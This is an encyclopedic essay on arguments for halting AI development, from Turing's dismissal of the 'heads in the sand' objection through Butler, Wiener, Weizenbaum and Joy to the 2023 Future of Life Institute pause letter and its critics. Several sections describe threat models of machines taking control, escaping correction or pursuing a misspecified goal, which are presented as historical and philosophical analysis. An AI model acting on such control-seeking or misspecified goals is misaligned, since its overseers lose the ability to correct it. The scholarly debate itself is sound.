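# Halting AI for fear of its consequences, and whether Turing's dismissal still holds

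## What Turing dismissed in 1950

People who propose a halt to artificial intelligence (AI) want researchers, companies or governments to stop working, temporarily or permanently, on machines that can do what human thought does. They usually fear that such machines might take people's livelihoods, escape their makers' control or, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Critics have replied that the fears are exaggerated, that nobody could enforce a halt, or that a halt would do more harm than good.

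Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who helped break the German Enigma codes and whose theory of computation underlies the digital computer. In 1950 he called the fear of what thinking machines would bring the "heads in the sand" objection, gave it a few lines and declined to refute it. He was answering people who took that fear as a reason to think such machines impossible. Later calls for a halt assume that the machines are possible, and it is far from obvious that his answer works against them.

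### The paper and its nine objections

The passage comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the philosophical journal *Mind* published in October 1950. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it almost at once, because answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. This is the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. He guessed that in about fifty years a computer would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than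 a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questions.

Much of the paper then deals with nine objections:

1. God gives immortal souls to people and not to machines.
2. The consequences would be too dreadful (the heads in the sand objection).
3. Results in mathematical logic, Gödel's theorem among them, set limits to what any such machine can do.
4. A machine would feel nothing, whatever it wrote.
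5. There are things no machine will ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream.
6. A machine does only what we know how to order it to do, as Ada Lovelace wrote of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine.
7. The nervous system works continuously, and a digital computer works in discrete steps.
8. No set of rules covers everything a person might do.
9. People have telepathy and machines do not. (Turing, to the embarrassment of many later readers, thought the evidence for telepathy overwhelming.)

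Eight of these give some reason, good or bad, for thinking that machines fall short of human thought. The second gives only a wish.

### The passage itself

Turing wrote the objection in the voice of someone who holds it: "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful ..." Dreadful consequences are a reason to hope that machines cannot think, but the objection mistakenly treats them as a reason to believe it.

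Few people put the argument so openly, Turing wrote, but it affects most people who think about the subject. They want to believe that Man is "in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation". They would most like proof that he is *necessarily* superior, because then he could never lose "his commanding position". Turing saw the same feeling behind the popularity of the theological objection. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

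Turing replied in two sentences that the argument was not "sufficiently substantial to require refutation" and that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He did not explain the joke, but it probably refers to the theological objection he had just discussed, where he suggested that God is free to give a soul to an elephant if He sees fit, and by the same reasoning to a machine. If souls also migrate, an intellectual who fears superior machines could be reborn as one.

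Turing returned to the point at the end of the mathematical objection. He thought people who argue from mathematics would mostly accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion, whereas believers in the first two objections "would probably not be interested in any criteria". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes Turing as answering all nine objections through the imitation game. That description fits the second objection badly, since Turing does not mention the game in that passage. His later remark explains why the game would have been useless there. A person whose belief never depended on what machines do will not give it up because a machine does well.

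### Why the belief form fails

The objection as Turing stated it, here called the belief form, is that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful. The premise would support the conclusion only if it were more likely to be true when thinking machines are impossible than when they are possible. But it only describes what would happen if machines could think, so one can accept it with equal confidence whether or not they can. Learning that the consequences would be dreadful therefore leaves the probability that thinking machines are possible unchanged: P(possible | dreadful) = P(possible).

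The inference could be repaired by adding that a benevolent God would not permit anything so terrible, which would make the dreadfulness count as evidence. But the objection would then be theological, and Turing dealt with theology separately. People who dread a thinking machine may also decide against building it, which lowers the chance that it will ever exist. This is true, but it concerns what people will do, not what machines could do. It also depends on people who doubt the objection's conclusion, because somebody who is sure that machines cannot think has no reason to refrain from trying to make one that does.

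### The action form and its four premises

That second revision leads to the argument that matters for policy. In its action form, the objection is that thinking machines are possible and their consequences may be dreadful, so people should not build them, or not yet. This argument needs four premises.

1. The machines are possible.
2. The expected harm is grave.
3. People can bring a halt about.
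4. A halt is worth its cost.

The first premise contradicts the conclusion of the belief form. It also doesn't require that machines can think, which was Turing's question, because a machine that plans, persuades and designs weapons is dangerous enough whether or not it counts as thinking.

The second premise is about *expected* harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Its defenders don't have to predict a catastrophe, because a modest chance of a very large one may be enough, but they then need to explain why that chance is more than negligible.

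The third and fourth premises are practical, and a critic can grant the first two in full and still reject the conclusion on either of them. Let D be the reduction in expected harm if a halt holds, p the chance that it does hold, and C the expected cost of trying, including benefits that arrive late or never. The argument then goes through only if

p × D > C.

If rivals carry on, p is close to zero. A halt that binds only the most careful developers could make D negative by leaving the work to careless ones. The version of the argument that ends in "not yet" also depends on the time gained being used to reduce the harm, since otherwise the halt only delays it.

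Turing's reply does not address any of this. His complaint that the argument lacks substance is fair against the inference from dread to impossibility, but the action form does not make that inference. Vanity might explain, as he suggests, why some people fear losing command over the world, but it does not show that their command is secure, since people can fear a real danger for a foolish reason. Consolation is for losses that nobody can prevent or that are not worth preventing. By recommending it here, Turing assumes that premise three or premise four is false, and his paper gives no argument against either.

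The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same distinction between the two forms. The entry describes three fears: that people would lose their best reason for thinking themselves superior to everything else, that machines might supplant them, and that machines might dominate them, even enslaving or exterminating them. It says that none of these fears counts against the claim that machines can think, but that someone who took them seriously and was persuaded that such machines are possible might find in them "reasons for giving up on the project". The entry doesn't assess whether the worries are any good, which it calls a major task and which is the question at issue in premise two. Turing's diagnosis fits the first fear reasonably well, since that fear is mostly a matter of pride. It fits the other two much less well, because enslavement would be just as bad for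 people with no pride.

### What there is to stop

In 1950, the idea of building a thinking machine was fairly simple. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write the whole program by hand "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, so he proposed a machine that would learn as a child does.

Today's AI systems do learn, though not much like children. A model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training run is the computation that sets those values, mostly from large collections of data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips, which companies house in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The gravest fears are about superintelligence,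 an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work.

So a call to stop "building AI" could refer to at least four activities, and it matters a good deal which one:

- Research. Stopping it would end the search for better methods. This reaches furthest and is the hardest to police, since a few people with modest computers can do useful work.
- Training. A limit on the size of training runs would prevent larger models and leave existing ones in use. Very large runs are comparatively easy to find because of the chips and electricity they need.
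- Release. A developer could finish a model and keep it from the public. It could also go on using the model internally, so this does little about dangers that arise inside the company.
- Construction of data centres. Stopping it would limit the computing power available in later years but would not affect chips that companies have already installed.

Halts also differ in how they end. A pause is a stop of limited or conditional length, after which work resumes. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop that lasts until stated conditions are met. A prohibition is a legal ban on an activity, with or without conditions for lifting it. Premises three and four can be true for one combination and false for another. A six-month pause in large training runs sacrifices far less than a permanent prohibition of research, and probably achieves much less.

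### What Turing expected to happen

Turing dismissed the fear, but his other statements from these years suggest that he did not think the machines would be harmless.

Turing had drafted the objection two years earlier. *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory first published in 1968, listed five objections to intelligent machines. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have any rivals in intellectual power. Turing wrote that intellectuals felt this as much as anyone and had more to lose. He added that everyone who admits such rivals are possible agrees that their arrival would be "very disagreeable". He compared it with another animal species superseding us, which he called indisputably possible in theory.

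The second objection of 1948 was a religious belief that any attempt to construct such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". So Turing had met an argument against building them, though it was based on impiety rather than harm. He dismissed both objections as "purely emotional" and thought that argument could do little to overcome them, though the actual production of the machines "would probably have some effect". That is a good answer to the first objection, because a working machine would prove the doubters wrong. It doesn't answer people who say that nobody should build the machine, because building it wouldn't show that it should have been built. In 1950 Turing gave a proper reply to the charge of irreverence when he discussed the theological objection, arguing that making thinking machines usurps God's power of creating souls no more than having children does.

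A complaint closer to the modern one had also appeared in the newspapers by then. In June 1949 *The Times* printed Turing's view that a machine might enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, wrote in to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from this programme, and raised the possibility that the machines would be hostile. None of the nine objections in Turing's 1950 paper corresponds to Trethowan's letter.

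Turing went further in two radio talks of 1951. The BBC broadcast one, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. In it he mainly defended the view that digital computers can reasonably be described as brains, but he also considered the consequences. A thinking machine might be cleverer than its makers, he said, "and then where should we be?" People might keep such machines under control, perhaps by cutting the power at crucial moments, but they would still feel humbled as a species. He said we run a similar risk from pigs and rats, but no longer worry about it because they have lived beside us for so long without growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

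Turing went on to say that speakers on this subject customarily offer a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. A year after recommending consolation, he declined to offer this kind, because he believed that no such bounds exist. He did "hope and believe", in the exact words he had given his imaginary objector, that nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, since the results would have something of the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers. The phrase involves no fallacy here, because it concerns a choice that people will make. His remark is also a mild case of arguing against building something because the result would be unpleasant.

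The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), aired on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. It argued against the claim that you cannot make a machine to think for you. Turing asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences of building them. He expected great opposition, partly religious and partly from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He said the intellectuals were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with what the machines were saying. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", he thought. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

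By 1951, Turing accepted premise one outright and was forecasting the event that leads many people to accept premise two, but he did not conclude that anyone should refrain from building thinking machines. He ended the 1950 paper with the hope that machines will eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields", and with advice on whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine English.

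### Was he serious?

How much weight these forecasts deserve depends on how seriously Turing meant them, and his readers disagree about that. His friend, the logician Robin Gandy, remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle.

Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings in *The Essential Turing* (2004), called the vision at the end of the *Heretical Theory* talk hackneyed and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." He was describing how stale the idea had become by the early 2000s, after decades of robot films, which is no reason to think the forecast wrong. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015, thought Turing was gently mocking the fear of runaway machines. But she thought his remark about feeling humbled was partly serious, and that he seemed almost to welcome the lesson.

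Gonçalves holds that Turing used irony to put forward ideas that his contemporaries found strange and shocking. He reads the forecasts as satire, aimed mainly at intellectuals in positions of power and much less at humanity in general. There is good evidence for that target, since Turing mentions intellectuals with something to lose in his 1948 report, his 1950 paper and the *Heretical Theory* talk. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he had already said that the "masters" of the new computers might refuse to let the machine take over their jobs and would protect themselves with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He called that reaction a very real danger. Gonçalves asks why people contest the automation of white-collar work when they often treat the automation of blue-collar work as acceptable. He also credits Turing with hoping that learning machines, each brought up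 by an individual owner, would spread power more evenly, but the evidence for this seems weaker. Part of it is a remembered joke about proud owners repeating the funny thing their machine said that morning.

If Gonçalves is right about Turing's target, the 1950 dismissal is easier to understand and narrower in scope. Turing suspected that people who called thinking machines dreadful were protecting their own status. That suspicion is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it has little force against someone who fears for people with no status to protect.

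In *Rational or emotional?*, Wapniarski and Łupkowski (2024) side with Turing and extend his verdict to the present. They examine the 2016–2018 debate over self-driving cars, much of which was about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid an accident. They think emotion drove the debate, among academics as well as the public, and that this makes it unresolvable and irrelevant to any large philosophical conclusion. They find that people argued without resolution, reduced the question to practical matters, then abandoned it for the next technology, ChatGPT. They expect this pattern to repeat.

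The comparison with Turing's objection is loose. The people who worried about self-driving cars assumed that the cars could drive themselves, rather than inferring that they could not. They asked what the cars should do and who should be held responsible, which is much closer to the action form. A debate's emotional origin also does not settle whether the harm is real. By Wapniarski and Łupkowski's own account, the argument about cars eventually came down to questions of law, economics and engineering, which evidence can help answer.

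## Early calls not to build: Butler, Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy

The action form of the argument is older than Turing's paper, and people kept restating it long before any machine came close to general intelligence. They had little evidence, so they argued from analogies and from very simple machines. They disagreed about what the danger was, and therefore about what a halt should cover.

### A rival species

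Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand in the early 1860s. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius" and now collected in his *Canterbury Pieces*. The letter treated machinery as a new kingdom of life. Butler argued that machines descend from simpler machines, as the watch does from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people select the most useful designs much as nature selects among animals. He thought machines were changing much faster than animals do, and he expected the self-regulating devices that engineers kept adding to become for machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Machines would eventually keep people as people keep horses and dogs. He therefore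 called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine.

Butler anticipated the objection that this was impossible, and wrote that the impossibility would prove that "the mischief is already done" and that people were already slaves. This argument is poor because it treats any failure to stop a technology as evidence that the technology is dangerous.

The version in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is more careful. The narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machinery some five hundred years earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded it to do so, "The Book of the Machines". The treatise's author grants that existing machines are harmless and says he fears only the speed at which they are changing. He then answers objections:

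- Machines are not conscious. Neither was anything else on the early Earth, he replies, and consciousness came anyway.
- Machines cannot reproduce. Red clover cannot either without the humble bee, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People may be the machines' bees.
- Machines will always be servants. But "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". People stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would be extinct in six weeks.

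The author admits that, given the last reply, a halt would cause great hardship. He says that suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food. As a compromise, he proposes destroying the improvements of the last three hundred years and keeping earlier ones.

Some of his opponents would accept being superseded, since the machines would probably treat people well and the change might be ten thousand years away. He answers mostly with revulsion. He shrinks from the idea that anything could surpass his race, just as he would lose all self-respect if he believed that his remotest ancestors were not human. His revulsion about his ancestors gives the belief form of the objection, and readers of Darwin could see that it had led him to a false conclusion. The same revulsion about his descendants gives the action form, which at least concerns something people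 can affect. In both cases the motive is wounded pride, which Turing, who knew the novel, later saw behind the objection.

*Erewhon* also contains a rebuttal. A second Erewhonian writer argues that machines are detached limbs, not a rival species to fear, and that man is a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. His one serious worry is that machines will shelter weak people from competition, so that the human body degenerates. But his rebuttal doesn't answer the first writer's main worry, about machines that regulate themselves, because a limb does what its owner wants.

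The Erewhonians side with the first author. After arguing for several years over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen, they agree to destroy all machines invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include the mangle. A civil war follows and is said to kill half the population. The anti-machinists win using every known improvement in weaponry and several new inventions. They burn the engineering treatises, but antiquaries later work out what the old machines did.

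Butler's Erewhonian argues for three of the four premises: that the machines are possible, that the harm is grave, and that stopping it is worth "infinite suffering". He assumes the fourth, that his country can carry out a halt. The country does so, with horrifying consequences, and in these chapters Butler never considers what a neighbouring country with machines might have done to it.

Butler said he did not mean any of this seriously. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make absurd propositions plausible. His hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity. He had a motive to deny being serious, since some critics thought he was laughing at Darwin, whom he admired, but his other writings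 support him. In 1865 he had published the limb theory in *The Press*, presenting it as a whisky-fuelled reverie, and in 1901 he wrote that this view had led to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*. He had written both sides of the debate, and he went on to develop the rebuttal. The literary scholar Herbert Sussman suggests that Butler was being whimsical about machine evolution but may have been genuinely interested in whether living things are mechanisms. That seems about right, so the first well-known call to halt machine development was probably not sincere.

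### Machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took Butler's prediction seriously but did not rely on Butler's biological argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an essay in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. It used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as pieces and mobility. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it played markedly better than the man who had programmed it.

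Wiener's main argument was that a machine may work so fast that it finishes a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. People may be able to stop the machine, but that ability is useless if they don't know when to use it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Turing's idea of cutting the power at crucial moments assumes that people can recognise those moments.

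In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine that decides when to launch missiles would have to learn from war games, because nobody would survive a real nuclear war to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country. Its makers, he wrote, had better be sure that they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

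None of this requires machines to be alive, conscious or hostile, which makes it a much better case for grave harm than Butler's. Wiener could also point to a working program as evidence that machines could outdo their makers, at least at checkers. But he didn't call for a halt. He rejected the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always better, and asked scientists to imagine where those powers might lead. In a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness", which suggests that he wanted people to think harder. He had gone further in his own conduct in 1947, when he publicly refused to supply a paper for work on guided missiles. Still, he never argued that a general halt was feasible or that it would do more good than harm.

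Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

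Samuel is right that a checkers program has no wants, but neither does the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. Wiener was worried about subsidiary intentions, the ones that follow from the instructions, because nobody may be able to work them out in time. The last step of Samuel's argument also depends on everyone finding a mechanical view of human action absurd, but Butler's Erewhonian held the mechanical view, arguing that food and warmth drive the engine driver much as they drive the engine.

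Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, accused him of having developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Samuel thought events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified. That was a reasonable reading of the record in 1981, although twenty years without a disaster are weak evidence about machines that nobody had yet built. Samuel also thought Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would remain far less complex than brains, and noted that new chips had narrowed the gap. He thought Wiener's calm conclusion still held, but admitted in a draft that the new chips would probably have made Wiener's obsession worse.

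The exchange reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which "IBM Experts" say that electronic brains pose no threat. Turing suspected the motives of intellectuals with status to lose, and that suspicion applies equally to reassurance from a company that sells computers.

### Work that no machine should do

By the 1970s, Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), an MIT computer scientist and prominent critic of AI, had stopped asking whether machines would get out of control. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed to find that people confided in it, and more disturbed when some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy.

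In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, such as judging and psychotherapy, whether or not they can. He thought a computer might reach the correct decision in a court case, but on a basis that no human being should accept, because it has not lived a human life. He also argued that people should not give computers work that demands wisdom, since nobody knows how to make computers wise.

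Weizenbaum objected most strongly to two sorts of project. The first, which he found obscene, included any that replaced human respect, understanding and love with a computer. The second had irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, and met no pressing need. He put automatic speech recognition in this group, partly because he expected governments to use it to listen in on phone calls. Biologists had recently set an example of restraint when they called in 1974 for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments.

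Weizenbaum's argument barely needs the premise that the machines are possible, which he was willing to grant for the sake of argument. He did argue for the premise about harm. Butler and Wiener feared bad outcomes, but Weizenbaum thought a computer judge would be wrong even if its verdicts were excellent. Improving the machine doesn't answer that objection, which is also hard to express as an expected loss and weigh against the losses from a halt. He relied on the consciences of individual scientists to bring a halt about, and he largely assumed that society would lose little by giving up the projects he disliked.

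John McCarthy (1927–2011), who named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He had a personal stake, since Weizenbaum had attacked him for asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that its moralising, being both vehement and vague, invited authoritarian abuse.

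This is a serious objection to Weizenbaum's broader claims, because someone would have to decide which research is obscene, and he gave no clear test. It is weaker against his specific examples, since a law that only human beings may pass sentence would be neither vague nor especially authoritarian. The later uses of speech recognition partly support both men. The technology lets people who cannot type use a computer, so giving it up would have done more harm than Weizenbaum supposed. But documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe American intelligence analysts using it to search recorded calls.

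### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the first of the four to propose a halt and explain at any length how it might work. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large state programme, but the new technologies would mostly require knowledge, so a small group might be able to misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves, so one escaped organism or robot could become millions. Machines in *Erewhon* breed only with human help, and Joy feared what would happen when they no longer needed it.

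He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This goes further than banning particular products, since it covers the research that would make them possible.

Joy argued for all four premises, though not equally well. He expected computers to be about a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for intelligent robots. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, and the later treaties against biological and chemical weapons, as evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology. He admitted that verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, would be difficult and would have to include private companies. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath and to report colleagues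 who broke it.

Joy's precedents are weaker than they look. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The precedents also involved governments giving up weapons, whereas Joy was asking companies to abandon research that might cure diseases and make a lot of money.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had helped to provoke Joy's essay, accepted that the dangers were real. He rejected broad relinquishment because it would sacrifice the benefits, require a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. If the last point is right, a halt could increase the danger. Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in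 the natural environment.

He also pointed out that computer viruses copy themselves, and that people have contained them without giving up software. But defenders usually learn about a new virus after it has infected someone's computer, and if a replicator were lethal, society might not survive that delay. Kurzweil replied that people would take deadly threats more seriously. They probably would, but a defence might still not be ready in time.

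John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid disputed Joy's forecast, arguing in a 2000 reply that he had extrapolated the technology and left out the society around it. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. Genetically modified food had recently seemed unstoppable too, until the public protested. Self-replicating nanotechnology hardly existed outside speculation.

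Brown and Duguid had good reason to doubt that the danger was close, but their examples of technologies that people resisted also support Joy, because they suggest that development can be held back without a totalitarian state. Brown and Duguid saw this resistance as part of how societies and technologies ordinarily shape each other, and so as a reason for less alarm. But such resistance usually begins when somebody raises an alarm, as Joy was trying to do.

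## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

Butler, Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy each wrote alone, mostly about machines that did not exist yet. The 2023 call for a halt came from a large group reacting to a product already on sale. On 14 March OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a model that could write working code and do well in law exams. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated eight days later. FLI is an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

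### What the letter asked for

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, label synthetic text and images, make companies liable for harm, and fund safety research.

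The proposed pause was far narrower than Joy's relinquishment. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw systems already on the market. The pause would stop only the largest training runs, which few companies could afford.

A company would have had trouble working out what to stop. The letter set the limit at systems more *powerful* than GPT-4, and the FAQs at models *larger* than GPT-4. These limits differ, because a small model trained with better methods can outperform a large one. Rivals also could not have checked whether a planned model was larger than GPT-4, because OpenAI had not published its size. It was also unclear when the pause would end. The signatories wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that the effects will be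 positive and the risks manageable, but did not say whether training could resume after six months if nobody was confident by then.

FLI warned of grave harm largely by asking questions, such as whether we should "automate away all the jobs" or risk losing control of our civilization. It also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit the growth of the computing power they use. FLI replied that this point had come.

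The letter supports the premise that people can bring about a halt with one sentence and a footnote. The footnote lists technologies that society has paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline (heritable DNA), gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. None of these involved rich companies racing to sell a popular product, so the list only weakly supports this premise, the one that critics attacked most.

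### Who signed, and why

FLI's page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026. The best-known signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Mila, a Quebec AI institute, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that its founder had also signed. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Some early signatures were forged, including one in the name of LeCun, who opposed the letter.

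For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. They put the total number of signatures at over 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with FLI's own count.

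Almost none of these people signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and few agreed with most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most talked about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and power concentrating in a few companies, and did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Some did share the older fear, including Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who cited Wiener on machines that give you what you asked for rather than what you wanted.

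People signed the letter mainly to get attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave cautious companies some justification for pausing. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance of being first to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers or ethicists stop them. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers blamed distrust, saying that no company dares to stop because each expects the others to carry on.

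Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is tiny and biased. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and mostly heard from people who had signed, which leaves out people who shared the worry but opposed a pause. We cannot infer from the sample how many of the other signatories felt the same way. But if so many of the early signatories expected no pause, a long list of names is poor evidence that experts thought a pause would work, though it is good evidence that they were alarmed.

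### Too speculative, too early, too short

Critics attacked the letter from several sides, and their objections partly contradict each other.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were among those who replied for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The letter cites their paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI poses profound risks, and they disliked how FLI had used it. They thought FLI was directing attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and pictures, and spreading biased or false text.

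DAIR's criticism is a little unfair to the letter, whose first two questions concern propaganda and jobs. It is also a little unfair to the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, most of whom had much the same worries as DAIR. But DAIR is right to criticize the remedy, because a pause in training larger models does nothing about harm from the models people already use, which FLI wanted to leave on the market.

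LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, thought human-level AI was still a long way off. In an online discussion in April 2023, they argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, and that a pause would delay benefits in areas such as education and medicine. LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. Ng also thought that only governments could stop every team, and that it would be terrible policy for them to pause a technology they did not understand.

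If the danger is decades away, a six-month pause now has drawbacks and almost no benefit. One reply is that safeguards take time to build. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) compares AI's present harms to a fire in the basement that has not yet reached the attic, and warns that by the time everyone agrees about the risks it will be too late to respond. The comparison supports preparing early more than it supports stopping early, and LeCun and Ng could accept early preparation. Manheim also counts LeCun among the critics who agree that nobody should build dangerous AI, so part of the dispute is about which systems are dangerous.

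Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. His article in *TIME* that month was titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that learning to build a safe one would take far longer than six months. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wrote that states should be prepared to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone broke it.

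Some signatories came close to this view. James Koppel, a software researcher, told Struckman and Kupiec that people should not pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind. But a larger potential loss doesn't make a halt easier to bring about, and Yudkowsky's version could start a war. His version is closer to the prohibition that FLI sought in 2025.

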